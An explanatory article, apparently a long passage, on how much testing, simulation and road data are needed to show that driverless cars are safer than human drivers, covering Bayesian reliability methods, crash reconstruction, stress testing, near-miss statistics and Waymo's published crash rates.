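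Simple arithmetic shows how much the shortcut depends on its assumption. A fleet's fatal crash rate is its crash rate times the share of its crashes that are fatal. On city streets, human drivers have 4.10 police-reported crashes per million miles and 0.018 fatal ones, so about one crash in 230 is fatal. Suppose a driverless fleet has 80 percent fewer crashes, or 0.82 per million miles. Its fatal crash rate would still be lower than that of human drivers unless its crashes were at least five times as likely to be fatal, or about one in 46.

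Ruling that out with 95 percent confidence from the fleet's own record takes about 137 crashes without a death. At 0.82 crashes per million miles, the fleet must drive 166 million miles to have that many crashes. The zero-failure bound for fatal crashes on city streets, 3 / 0.018, is also about 166 million miles. The crash rate cancels out, so the two distances are equal whatever the rate is. Counting crashes instead of deaths therefore saves miles only if the tester assumes something about how severe the crashes will be, and checking that assumption on the road takes as many miles as counting deaths.

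The assumption may still be reasonable. Few people would expect a car with 80 percent fewer crashes to have crashes that are five times as deadly, although the 20 percent that remain could well be the unusual ones. Crashes with serious injuries are probably a better guide to deaths than scrapes are, since they tend to involve speeds and victims similar to those in fatal crashes. The human rate for serious injury or death on city streets is 0.11 per million miles, so the zero-failure bound is about 27 million miles. Crash counts can also identify a bad car without waiting for deaths, because a couple of million miles will reveal whether a fleet crashes several times as often as people do.

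### The limit that aviation reached first

Researchers on aircraft software had already faced a harder form of this problem. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 NASA paper by Butler and Finelli, showed that statistical testing of such software would take an impractical amount of time. Lorenzo Strigini and Bev Littlewood, of City University in London, reached a similar conclusion the same year. A program makes the same error every time it receives the same inputs, so its failure rate is the rate at which it receives inputs that trigger an error.

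A typical target for a critical aircraft system is one failure in a billion hours. Under the zero-failure bound, demonstrating that rate takes 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 3,400 years for a test fleet of 100 aircraft flying nonstop. The human death rate on American roads, assuming an average speed of 25 miles an hour, is about 2.7 per 10 million hours, roughly 270 times the aviation target. A large taxi fleet can therefore gather this kind of evidence within a few years, which no airliner program can do before certification.

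Butler and Finelli examined two ways around the limit and rejected both. Reliability growth models still required excessive testing. The other was redundancy, in which separate teams write programs for the same job and the system fails only if the programs fail together. If each of two programs fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, they should fail together in about one hour in 10 billion. Testing each program to the one-in-100,000 level takes only about 300,000 hours.

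Multiplying two programs' failure rates assumes that they fail independently, but different programmers tend to find the same problems difficult. If each program fails once in 100,000 hours and just 1 percent of one program's failures coincide with the other's, the pair fails once in 10 million hours, 1,000 times as often as the multiplication suggests. Ruling out so small an overlap by experiment takes about as much testing as testing the pair directly. A car with a backup system has the same problem if fog or a strange object can make both systems fail at once.

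Littlewood and Strigini asked how much a test should change the opinion of someone who already has one. In Strigini's summary, the operation of an aircraft before certification added almost nothing to whatever the assessor could claim beforehand. A simple calculation shows why. If an assessor begins by treating every failure probability as equally likely and then sees *n* hours without a failure, the chance of another *t* hours without one is about

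*n* / (*n* + *t*).

After 10,000 failure-free hours, an assessor can give even odds that the next 10,000 will also be failure-free. The chance of another billion hours without failure is about one in 100,000. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) derives worst-case versions of such predictions for an assessor who cannot commit to a single prior belief.

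*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-critical electronics, highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding level but also recognizes that ultra-high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate that way.

### Evidence from before the road test

The zero-failure bound depends only on the miles a car has driven. Strigini finds this unrealistic, because any developer would take many other precautions that give some confidence in the car before it reaches the road. Bayesian inference can include that confidence. An assessor gives each possible failure rate a starting probability, called the prior, and updates these probabilities as the miles accumulate.

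A complete prior contains more opinions than anyone can justify, and the unjustified ones can determine the answer when the data contain few deaths or none. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako, Strigini and colleagues, 2020) proposes conservative Bayesian inference instead. The assessor makes only the few statements that the evidence supports. The method then searches every prior consistent with those statements and gives the least favorable result.

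Their example uses two statements. The assessor has confidence *θ* that the car's death rate is no higher than an engineering goal *ε*, and is certain that the rate is not below some tiny floor, since a tire can burst even if the software is perfect. Several kinds of evidence can support *θ*:

- results from simulated driving;
- verification of simple safety subsystems, such as one that brings the car to a stop without using machine learning;
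- the past record of similar systems that passed similar checks, and how many of them later proved free of safety faults.

If there are no deaths, the worst prior that fits these statements is a simple one. It places probability *θ* on a rate of exactly *ε*, and the rest on a rate just above the limit *p* that the assessor wants to rule out. Each mile without a death then shifts the odds slightly toward the safer car. To reach confidence *c*, the fleet needs

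*n* = ln[*c*(1 − *θ*) / ((1 − *c*)*θ*)] / (*p* − *ε*) miles.

Zhao and colleagues set *p* at the human rate and *ε* at one hundredth of it. They give the results for *θ* of 10 and 90 percent, and the other two rows come from the formula.

| Prior confidence that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers | Miles without a death for 95 percent confidence that it is at least as safe as they are |
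|---|---|
| 10 percent | 476 million |
| 50 percent | 273 million |
| 90 percent | 69 million |
| 95 percent | None |

Strong prior evidence cuts RAND's requirement of 275 million miles by three-quarters, weak prior evidence raises it, and 50 percent prior confidence leaves it almost unchanged. But 90 percent confidence that a car is 100 times safer than human drivers is a lot to have before it has driven on a public road. Much of the proof now depends on *θ* rather than on the road test, so a skeptic who disputes *θ* can dispute the result. The method's merit is that everyone can see which number to argue about. It also prevents one kind of overclaiming, because no amount of driving can support a claim stricter than *ε* unless the assessor has further evidence.

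A single death eliminates this saving. With *θ* at 90 percent, it raises the requirement from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion, well above the 435 million of the classical calculation. Under the worst prior, a good car is now nearly perfect and a death in it would be extremely unlikely, so the death is strong evidence that the car is bad. The result depends on the floor for the death rate, which Zhao and colleagues set at one death in a million billion miles. A floor 1,000 times higher would reduce the requirement from 1.6 billion miles to about 920 million, although no road test could distinguish between the two floors.

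Salako and Muhammad (2026) found a more extreme case in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*. They consider a monitor that checks each planned maneuver and either allows it or intervenes, and they count its decisions instead of miles. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger. Suppose the assessor sets a floor only for all failures together, and the monitor fails once. Enough correct decisions afterward will restore the lost confidence if the log records only that a failure occurred, but no number will if it also records the type.

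This happens because the prior allows that a good monitor may practically never make that type of error, so seeing one such error would rule out a good monitor entirely. The vaguer log leads to a more reassuring conclusion about the same events, and Salako and Muhammad warn that such conclusions can be dangerously optimistic. Setting a separate floor for each type of failure makes recovery possible again, but the assessor needs evidence for both floors.

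### Carrying evidence across an update

Conservative Bayesian inference also offers a middle course between discarding a fleet's record after every update and keeping all of it. Zhao and colleagues add one more statement, the assessor's confidence *φ* that the new version is no worse than the old one. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, just enough for 95 percent confidence that it is as safe as human drivers. The new version needs further miles of its own to reach the same confidence:

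| Confidence that the update did no harm | Further miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 100 percent | None |
| 99 percent | About 19 million |
| 80 percent | About 170 million |

A fleet that drives 4 million miles a week could cover 19 million miles in five weeks, but 170 million would take about ten months. A fleet that goes through three software versions in 11 months uses each for less than four months on average, so it would replace each version long before driving enough miles to prove it at 80 percent confidence. Developers therefore have to do most of the work of justifying an update before release, for example by running the new software through situations that the old version handled well.

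The new version needs 170 million miles, when the old one needed only 69 million from scratch, because the new version starts with weaker evidence. The old version began with 90 percent confidence that it had met a very demanding goal, while the new one is known only to be probably no worse than the old. A developer who verified the new version as thoroughly as the old would again need only 69 million miles.

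A very long safe record for the old version can even raise the requirement for the new one. As the safe miles accumulate, it becomes more likely that the old version was nearly perfect, and in the worst case, that is when the new version is more dangerous.

Later work links the size of the fleet to the evidence. Salako and Muhammad describe a proposal by Bishop and colleagues to deploy cars in stages. A worst-case prediction of failure-free operation covers only a limited period ahead, which contains the early risk, and safe driving in each stage improves the prediction for the next. This partly answers Strigini's concern about releasing an unproven car on a large scale, but the first stage still depends on evidence from before the road test.

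### When every surprise is new

The zero-failure bound applies to a car's total failure rate, however many causes contribute to it. But the number of causes matters a great deal to a developer trying to lower that rate. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Koopman argues that a developer who drives until something goes wrong, fixes it and drives on may never reach acceptable safety if the surprises have a heavy-tailed distribution, meaning that much of the total comes from very many kinds of event, each very rare.

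Three hypothetical cars each start with one failure every 10,000 miles. The light-tailed car has 100 kinds of failure, each occurring once in a million miles. The heavy-tailed car has a million kinds, each occurring once in 10 billion miles. The mixed car gets 90 percent of its failures from 100 common kinds and 10 percent from a million rare ones. Engineers fix each kind perfectly the first time it appears. A kind with rate *r* remains undiscovered after *n* miles with probability e^(−*rn*), so the remaining failure rate is the sum of *r* × e^(−*rn*) over all kinds.

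| Test miles driven | Light tail: one failure every … | Heavy tail: one failure every … | Mixed: one failure every … |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 miles | 10,000 miles | 10,000 miles |
| 1 million | 27,000 miles | 10,001 miles | 21,000 miles |
| 10 million | 220 million miles | 10,010 miles | 100,000 miles |
| 1 billion | Practically never | 11,000 miles | 101,000 miles |

After 10 million miles, engineers on the light-tailed car have fixed about 100 kinds of failure and have almost none left to find. Engineers on the heavy-tailed car have fixed about 1,000 kinds but have improved the car by only 0.1 percent, because each fix removes a problem that it would probably not have met again for billions of miles.

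The mixed car's early progress is the most misleading. It gains a full nine of reliability in its first 10 million miles, then improves so slowly that the next nine would take about 230 billion miles of driving and fixing. Anyone who extended its early curve would expect it to match the light-tailed car.

Engineers can get a warning of this from test records if they count how often each kind of failure appears before they fix it. In *n* miles, the expected number of kinds seen exactly once is the sum of *rn* × e^(−*rn*) over all kinds, which is *n* times the expected failure rate of the kinds not yet seen. Dividing the number of kinds seen once by the miles driven therefore estimates the failure rate that will remain after every known problem is fixed. The heavy-tailed car would have about 1,000 such kinds in 10 million miles, so its estimated remaining rate is one failure in 10,000 miles,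 the same as before any fixes. The light-tailed car would probably have none. The estimate depends on how engineers sort failures into kinds, since two crashes with oddly loaded trailers could count as one kind or two.

A heavy tail becomes more visible as the fleet grows. *Internal Concerns at Uber Before March Fatal Crash* (Squair, 2018) summarizes Koopman's point that very rare events begin to appear once a company goes into production with many more vehicles. After its first round of fixes, the mixed car would fail about once in a test program of 100,000 miles. A fleet of these cars driving 4 million miles a week would have about 40 failures a week, nearly all of them new.

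It is still uncertain how heavy the real tail is. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* that a power law fits the variability of both human and automated driving, especially far from the average. Under a power law, values become rare only slowly as they get more extreme. This is consistent with Koopman's concern, but the finding describes how vehicles move rather than how many kinds of failure they have.

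The example is also too pessimistic in assuming that each fix cures only one kind of failure. A good fix often covers many related kinds. Software that learns to stop for any large object in its lane does not need to be trained separately on sofas, ladders and fallen trees. Koopman expects that generalizing from road data to whole classes of unusual situations will help. He also wants cars to detect when they do not understand a situation, so that they can stay safe even if it is new to them. In a later essay, *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, he calls remote assistance, in which a person helps the car from a distance, the "unlikely hero" of the problem. But a car will not request help with an error it does not detect.

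## Constructed tests: simulation, replayed crashes and near misses

Developers can study rare situations without waiting for them to happen to their own cars. They can replay a crash that happened to someone else, search a simulator for new ones, or use near misses to estimate how often collisions should occur. Some of these methods cut the driving needed to estimate a crash rate by a factor of thousands. But they all rely on a model of traffic, so the estimate leaves out any situation missing from the model, however often it occurs on the road.

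### Replaying fatal crashes

Crash reconstruction uses police reports, photographs, witness statements and recorded vehicle data to work out each road user's position and speed in the seconds before impact. An engineer can then simulate what would have happened with a different driver in one of the vehicles. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021) did this for crashes in Chandler, Arizona, with Waymo's software as the driver, in *Waymo simulated driving behavior in reconstructed fatal crashes*.

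Waymo began with all 107 fatal crashes in the city from 2008 to 2017 rather than picking cases by hand, though it decided which to exclude. Records were unavailable for 15 crashes, and one road had changed too much since. Waymo also excluded roles its car could not take, such as motorcyclist or pedestrian, roads it had not mapped, and roads with speed limits above 45 miles an hour. That left 72 crashes and 91 roles, because in some crashes the software could replace either driver. An outside engineering firm reconstructed the crashes without knowing the purpose of the work or that Waymo would run the simulations.

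When Waymo's software replaced the original driver, Waymo adjusted the timing so that the two vehicles would still collide if neither reacted. Otherwise the test would have been too easy, because software that keeps to the limit where the original driver was speeding might avoid the collision only by arriving later. The other vehicle took no evasive action, even if its real driver had, which generally made the test harder. Waymo ran each case five times and kept the worst result.

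| Role given to Waymo's software | Simulations | Crash avoided | Less severe | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initiator, whose unexpected move began the conflict | 52 | 52 | 0 | 0 |
| Responder, who had to react to that move | 39 | 32 | 4 | 3 |

In all three unchanged cases, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. Waymo's public account, *Replaying real life* (2021), emphasized that the software avoided or mitigated every other crash, including all 20 simulations with a pedestrian or cyclist.

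The perfect score as initiator is less impressive than it looks, because the human drivers had started these crashes by running red lights, drifting out of their lanes or turning without a large enough gap. Software that stops at red lights and stays in its lane avoids many such crashes by design. The result also can't show how often the software would start kinds of crashes that humans don't, as Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge.

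The responder results are more informative. In 20 of the 32 avoided crashes, the software needed no hard braking or sharp steering, which suggests that many of the original drivers missed early signs of danger. But there were only 39 cases, which, treated as a random sample, would be compatible with a true success rate of about 67 to 91 percent.

That range doesn't include errors in the reconstructions. Scanlon and colleagues used one version of each crash and mostly left out the surrounding traffic. The road was dry in every crash for which the records gave road conditions. They note that the software avoided some intersection crashes by small margins. A car at 45 miles an hour covers two meters in a tenth of a second, so a small timing error could turn a miss into a crash or the reverse.

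Waymo's later road record is a partial check on the Chandler results. Through June 2026, Waymo reported 96 percent fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections than its human benchmark, but only 48 percent fewer front-to-rear injury crashes, the smallest reduction it lists for any crash type. This pattern fits the Chandler results, since a car can do little about a driver who hits it from behind. The comparison is only rough, because the front-to-rear category also includes crashes in which a Waymo hits the car ahead, and few injury crashes are fatal.

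### An attentive driver as the benchmark

Doing better than drivers who were in fatal crashes is a low standard, because many of them were impaired. Waymo therefore built a model of a sober driver who is always watching the hazard, called NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on the conflict"). Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues point out in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (2022) that no real person drives this consistently.

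The modeled driver starts with an expectation, such as that an oncoming car will wait before turning left. As the car begins to turn, evidence against that expectation accumulates. The driver reacts after a delay that depends on how quickly the evidence accumulates. Waymo fits this delay to recordings of real driving. The modeled driver then brakes at up to 8.3 meters per second squared and may also swerve.

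Waymo ran this comparison on the Chandler responder cases. It excluded the three rear-end crashes that neither driver could have prevented and the 20 cases that its software had avoided without urgent action. Waymo's software avoided 12 of the remaining 16 crashes, and the modeled driver avoided 10. The software reduced the risk of serious injury by 93 percent relative to the original crashes, and the modeled driver reduced it by 84 percent.

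Avoiding two more crashes than the modeled driver is weak evidence that Waymo's software drives better. If the two were equally good and their outcomes differed in two cases, both cases would favor Waymo one time in four. The injury estimates are more persuasive. In all six cases where at least one of the two crashed, the estimated injury risk was lower with Waymo's software, mainly because it reacted sooner. In three of the six, the modeled driver had not begun to react before impact.

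The comparison covers emergency reactions only. The modeled driver takes over from Waymo's software when the conflict begins, so it starts at the software's speed and position. In one case, this made the modeled outcome slightly worse than the original crash, because the human in that crash had been driving a little slower than the software. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026) republished the study through SAE International with the same counts, so the later version is not new evidence.

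*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes a larger program in which Waymo also uses NIEON as a pass mark. The program uses thousands of constructed situations, and its results can support a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough. The value of those results depends on the quality of the driver model behind the pass mark.

Under UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping on highways, European regulators use two models of their own to help judge which crashes a "competent and careful" driver could prevent. *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2024) tested both on 38 near-crashes in which another car cut in front of a human driver.

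The "competent and careful" driver model registers a cut-in once the other car is more than 0.375 meters from the center of its lane. It then waits 1.15 seconds and brakes only if the time to collision, the gap divided by the closing speed, is under two seconds. It crashed in three of the 38 cases, though the real drivers had avoided a crash in all of them. The Fuzzy Safety Model, which brakes in proportion to the threat, generally braked much earlier than real drivers. An automated car could therefore do better than one official model and worse than the other in the same situation.

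### Searching for failures

A replayed crash can show how a car handles a situation but not how often the car will crash. Importance sampling estimates that rate by simulating dangerous situations more often than they occur, then giving each one less weight. Suppose that situation *x* has probability *f*(*x*) in traffic and that a tester draws it with probability *q*(*x*). After *N* simulations, the estimated crash probability is

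*p̂* = (1/*N*) × Σ *C*(*xᵢ*) × *f*(*xᵢ*) / *q*(*xᵢ*),

where *C*(*xᵢ*) is 1 if the car crashes in simulation *i* and 0 if it does not.

For example, suppose that one cut-in in 10,000 is severe, and that the car crashes in a fifth of severe cut-ins and in no others. The true crash probability is one in 50,000, so ordinary simulation needs about 5 million cut-ins to produce 100 crashes. If the tester makes half the simulated cut-ins severe, 1,000 are enough, which is 5,000 times fewer. To correct for the extra severe cut-ins, the tester gives each crash a weight of 0.0001 / 0.5, or 0.0002. The estimated crash probability is then 100 × 0.0002 / 1,000, which is again one in 50,000.

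*Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios* (2016) applied the method to a simulated automated car. The estimated rate of conflicts converged to the one from ordinary simulation. The method reduced the number of runs needed more for crashes and injuries than for conflicts, because ordinary simulation needs more runs to produce rarer events.

Importance sampling can give badly wrong estimates if the tester concentrates the simulations on the wrong situations. Suppose the car in the example also has a hidden fault that makes it crash in one of every 10,000 ordinary cut-ins, which makes its true crash probability six times higher. The tester simulates only 500 ordinary cut-ins, so about 95 percent of such tests will miss the fault and give the same estimate as before. In the rest, a single unexpected crash has a weight of about 2 and raises the estimate roughly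 a hundredfold. The estimates are correct on average, but almost any single one will be far too low or far too high.

Adaptive stress testing has a different aim, which is to find the most likely way for the car to fail. Researchers first developed it for systems that keep aircraft from colliding. The tester lists disturbances, such as a pedestrian's movements and errors in the car's sensors, and gives each a probability. A search algorithm then looks for the sequence of disturbances *x₁*, *x₂*, … that ends in a crash and has the largest

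Σ log *P*(*xₜ*),

which is the most probable such sequence if the disturbances are independent. If a car would hit a pedestrian after three successive sensor errors, or if she ran into the road at an Olympic sprinter's speed, the search should return the sensor errors. Koren and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, tried two search algorithms on a simulated car approaching a crosswalk. The one that used deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns from rewards, found likelier failures with fewer simulations.

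The most likely failure may account for little of the total risk. Suppose one failure sequence has a probability of one in 100,000, and 10,000 others each have a probability of one in 100 million. Fixing the most likely one would remove only 9 percent of the crashes. Because of this heavy tail, adaptive stress testing is better for deciding what to fix next than for estimating the remaining risk.

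Newer search methods use language models. *Teach-to-Crash* (2026) uses them to write collision scenarios for CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Many simulated crashes are useless to engineers because no driver could have avoided them, so the study also estimated the share that were avoidable. About 40 percent were avoidable with CARLA's built-in driving software and 84 percent with a learned controller in the same setup.

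Those shares are probably too high. A crash counted as avoidable if, at any sampled moment shortly before it, the car had five meters of space to the side or enough room ahead to stop. The formula for stopping distance gives about 33 meters at 45 miles an hour, with no allowance for reaction time. A half-second delay would add ten meters.

A test can include unavoidable crashes without distorting its results. *ReactBench-AD* (2026) inserts hazards into the path of automated driving models. When the hazard was half a second away, hard braking could not have prevented a collision in 22 percent of cases in one dataset and 28 percent in another. Removing those cases changed the measured improvements by at most 0.2 percentage points.

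### Traffic that learns to cause crashes

In most simulated traffic, the other cars drive normally and dangerous events are rare. Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, trained the surrounding cars to make dangerous maneuvers at moments when a crash was possible. Because such moments are rare, they removed the uneventful parts of the training data and joined the rest. They weighted the results, as in importance sampling, to estimate the crash rate in normal traffic. They also tested a real automated car on highway and urban test tracks, adding simulated vehicles to its surroundings.

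They reported that this made evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. If the same gain applied to the 8.8 billion miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated would be needed to estimate a death rate, the distance would fall to between 88,000 and 8.8 million miles.

But the method speeds up only the test driving needed to estimate a crash rate in the modeled traffic, not the collection of data on how real people drive. If a dangerous maneuver occurs once in 100 million miles, researchers still need several hundred million miles of recorded traffic to estimate its frequency well. If they set that frequency at a tenth of its true value, the estimated rate of crashes from that maneuver will also be a tenth of what it should be, and more simulation will make the estimate more precise without correcting the error.

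Adversarial cars can also drive in ways that people do not. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) presents CrashSim, which generates scenarios from records of real crashes. In its scenarios, a driver forms an intention, notices the risk and reacts before the collision. In the study, the timing of these stages matched real crashes better than it did in competing methods. This should make the tests more relevant, but the records describe how human drivers crash, and a driverless car may crash in other ways.

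### From near misses to contact

Near misses are far more common than crashes. The 38 near-crashes that Olleja and colleagues used came from 685 dangerous cut-ins recorded in a large study of American drivers. Only three of the 685 were crashes. A fleet can therefore record many near misses before its first serious crash, but it needs a way to convert them into a crash rate.

One way to assess a near miss is to work out how it would have ended without a person's help, as Google did for driver takeovers in its first California report. For *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), Waymo did the same in simulation with its 2019 software. In 6.1 million miles of driving that year, it counted 18 actual contacts and 29 more that occurred only in simulation. The simulated count depends partly on a model of how other road users would have reacted.

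Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics first applied to problems such as floods, uses the near misses directly. The tester records the shortest time to collision in each encounter and keeps those below a threshold *u*. The theory says that, for a low enough threshold, the amounts *y* by which encounters fall below it approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution. The share of them that fall short by more than *y* is

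(1 + *ξy*/*σ*)^(−1/*ξ*), or e^(−*y*/*σ*) if *ξ* is 0,

where *σ* sets the scale and *ξ* sets how quickly the tail dies away. Contact occurs when the time to collision reaches zero, so *y* = *u*. Multiplying the share at that point by the number of encounters below the threshold gives the expected number of crashes.

*The extreme value theory approach to safety estimation* (Songchitruksa and Tarko, 2006) used this theory to estimate right-angle collisions at 12 intersections with traffic lights. At seven, the estimate fell within the range that past crash records implied. The observation periods were short and the estimates imprecise, but simulations suggested that three to six weeks of observation could give estimates about as precise as those from four years of crash counts.

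The answer can depend heavily on the threshold. Suppose that in 100,000 miles a car has 1,000 encounters below two seconds, with an average shortfall of 0.4 seconds. Of these, 60 are also below one second, with an average shortfall of 0.25 seconds from that lower threshold. The fitted scale is the average shortfall times (1 − *ξ*).

| Threshold | Tail shape *ξ* | Predicted contacts per million miles |
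|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 0 | 67 |
| 1 second | 0.25 | 20 |
| 1 second | 0 | 11 |
| 1 second | −0.25 | 1 |
| 1 second | −0.33 | 0 |

Lowering the threshold from two seconds to one cuts the prediction from 67 contacts per million miles to 11, even though the car and its record are the same. A low threshold is sounder in theory, because the encounters are closer to a crash, but it leaves fewer data. Sixty encounters determine the tail shape only to within about 0.25 either way, so the rate could be anywhere from one to 20 contacts per million miles. Human drivers have about 9 to 20 crashes with damage or injury per million miles on city streets, so the car could be far safer than human drivers or no safer.

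The choice of measure matters too. A car one meter behind a truck at the same speed has an infinite time to collision, because the gap is not closing, but it would hit the truck almost at once if the truck braked hard.

A more fundamental problem is that a driverless car's worst crashes may not be extreme versions of its near misses. Extrapolating from near misses to crashes works only if the same process produces both. A car might brake early for everything it detects but fail to detect one rare kind of trailer. Its near misses would then come almost entirely from objects it detected, and would provide little information about its risk of hitting such a trailer.

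### Simulators that generate video

Simulation can also miss failures by making perception too easy. A simulator that gives the driving software a perfect list of nearby objects cannot reveal that the car's cameras would have missed one. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* criticizes earlier methods for ignoring perception or representing it with a simple correction factor. Test tracks use real sensors, but running enough track tests for every software release would take too long. In the Chandler study, Waymo simulated its sensors' range, field of view and delays, but only at their typical performance.

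Another approach uses world models, generative AI systems that take a camera image and a planned path and produce video of what might happen next. Waymo is among the companies developing them. Because world models produce images, they could test a car's perception as well as its decisions, but they are trained on recordings that almost always end safely.

*Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) measured the effect by having each world model continue 100 dashcam recordings of real collisions from half a second before impact. Of two existing research models, Vista produced a collision in only 9 percent of the scenes and GEM in only 12 percent. In the others, the car often left its assigned path, the gap stopped closing or the other vehicle vanished. A developer who used Vista to simulate scenes like these would miss most of the crashes.

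The researchers then trained a new model on a roughly equal mix of ordinary driving and accident videos. It produced a collision in 86 percent of the scenes. It produced false collisions in 8 percent of safe clips from the accident collection and in at most 1 percent of clips from ordinary driving.

A false-collision rate of even 1 percent is far too high for estimating how often a car crashes. If one clip in a million should end in a collision, a million simulated clips could contain 10,000 false collisions and probably only one real one. The new model is more useful for choosing between maneuvers in a situation that is already dangerous. In six trials, the researchers recorded a van approaching a pedestrian dummy, then used the models to choose between braking and driving on. Once the dummy entered the van's path, choices based on the new model were correct in every frame tested, compared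 with 30 percent of frames for Vista. But a person drove the van at low speed, so the trials did not test whether the model could control a car.

### Situations missing from the model

A fleet's crash rate is the sum, over all situations, of how often each occurs times the chance that the car crashes in it. Constructed tests can measure that chance well for the situations they include. Suppose the tests correctly show that those situations produce 0.2 crashes per million miles. If a car meets one of the omitted situations every 200,000 miles on average, and crashes in a tenth of those encounters, the omitted situations add another 0.5 crashes per million miles. The true rate is then 0.7, three and a half times the estimate, and more runs of the same tests would not reveal the difference.

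Some omissions come from the data, because the Chandler study drew on crashes of human-driven cars from years before driverless taxis were common. Scanlon and colleagues note that human drivers may misjudge what a driverless car will do or behave differently around one, causing kinds of crashes that aren't in the records.

Developers reply that they don't rely on a fixed set of tests. Waymo considers every collision it observes, in its own road testing or in outside crash databases, for its test collection. It can also vary the details of a reconstructed crash to create many related tests, and it reruns recorded drives with new software to look for failures specific to automated driving. In *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), the company wrote that neither simulation nor actual driving is enough by itself to decide confidently that a system is ready.

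Waymo has a commercial interest in this argument. The Axios article *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* reported in August 2026 that the safety standards Waymo wants for the industry would favor its head start in testing and road data. The argument is still sound, because road driving is the only one of these methods that can reveal a situation nobody thought to model.

But it does so slowly. A fleet that drives 4 million miles a week will encounter a situation that occurs once in 10 million miles about every two and a half weeks. A situation that occurs once in a billion miles will take nearly five years on average to appear, and may cause a crash when it does. The company also has to recognize that something unusual happened, which is hard if the car got through it without damage.

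After adding a new situation to the test collection, engineers can check that the software handles it and any variations they create. If they tune the software on those same tests, passing them becomes weaker evidence that it will handle other situations, so some tests should stay hidden from the people who write the software. It also remains uncertain how often the situation occurs. A single sighting is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 40 times lower to nearly six times higher than the sighting suggests, and only more road miles can narrow that range.

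## Road records: crash rates of driverless fleets against human drivers

Anyone with a driverless fleet's crash reports and mileage can compare its crash rate with that of human drivers. In the United States, only Waymo regularly publishes its driverless mileage. Its latest release runs through June 2026 and covers 92.1 million miles in Phoenix, 82.4 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67.1 million in Los Angeles, 21.1 million in Austin and 8.6 million in Atlanta.

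Waymo compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with the number that average human drivers would have over the same distance in the same places. The first three counts below are calculated from the rates and percentages Waymo publishes, and the other three are Waymo's own figures. The last column accounts for random variation in Waymo's count but treats the human rate as exact.

| Crash outcome | Waymo | Human drivers, same distance | Reduction | 95 percent range |
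|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Injury crash with a pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% | 84% to 97% |
| Injury crash with a cyclist | 9 | 65 | 86% | 74% to 94% |
| Injury crash with a motorcyclist | 8 | 43 | 82% | 63% to 92% |

Waymo reports 55 fewer crashes with serious injury or death than expected from human drivers, a reduction of 94.82 percent. This implies three actual crashes against 58 expected. The city figures match, with one crash in Phoenix, two in San Francisco and none elsewhere.

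Three crashes is a small count, so the fleet's true rate is uncertain. A fleet that averaged 8.8 such crashes over this distance would have three or fewer only 2.5 percent of the time, and one that averaged 0.6 would have three or more just as rarely. Dividing these averages by 58 gives 15 percent and 1 percent of the human rate, a reduction of between 85 and 99 percent.

Waymo's reported reduction in serious-injury crashes has grown with each recent release. It was 92 percent through December 2025 and 94 percent through March 2026 (Waymo, 2026). Both figures are consistent with the same three crashes over fewer miles, so the fleet seems to have driven about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026 without another one. That is encouraging but doesn't prove that the cars improved, because at its earlier crash rate the fleet would have had about a one-in-six chance of no such crash over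 that distance.

Waymo's serious-injury crash rate is 100 percent lower than that of human drivers in Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, but the Atlanta result is much weaker evidence than the Los Angeles one. Over the distance Waymo drove, human drivers would have had about ten serious-injury crashes in Los Angeles but only about two in Atlanta. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have none in Atlanta about 15 percent of the time. The Los Angeles figure may also change. The Machine Record's *A car that had struck a pedestrian on Venice Boulevard* describes a crash there on July 26, after the data end, in which a car seriously injured a pedestrian, crossed into the opposite lane and hit a Waymo. Waymo counts the worst injury to anyone in the whole sequence, so this crash will count against it if the police report records the injury as serious.

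### Which crashes companies must report

Waymo takes its crash counts from the reports it must send to NHTSA. Under the agency's Standing General Order, in force since 2021, a company must report certain crashes if the automation was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. At first the order covered almost any contact that caused damage, but NHTSA raised the threshold on June 16, 2025.

According to Waymo's release notes (2025), crashes with injuries still count under the new rule, but a crash without injuries counts only if it caused over $1,000 in damage, involved a single vehicle, or involved the automated car hitting another vehicle or object. If two cars touch and do $500 of damage, for example, the company must report the crash only if its car hit the other one. No record of human crashes works this way, so Waymo has stopped comparing its rate of minor crashes with a human one.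 The change doesn't affect the outcomes in the table above.

The new threshold does affect trends in the raw totals. The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* reported that Waymo's crashes fell from about 57 per million miles in 2023 to fewer than six in 2026. Some of that fall is probably due to the new threshold. Even as the rate fell, the number of crashes in Los Angeles County rose from 69 in 2024 to 219 in 2025, because the fleet drove much farther.

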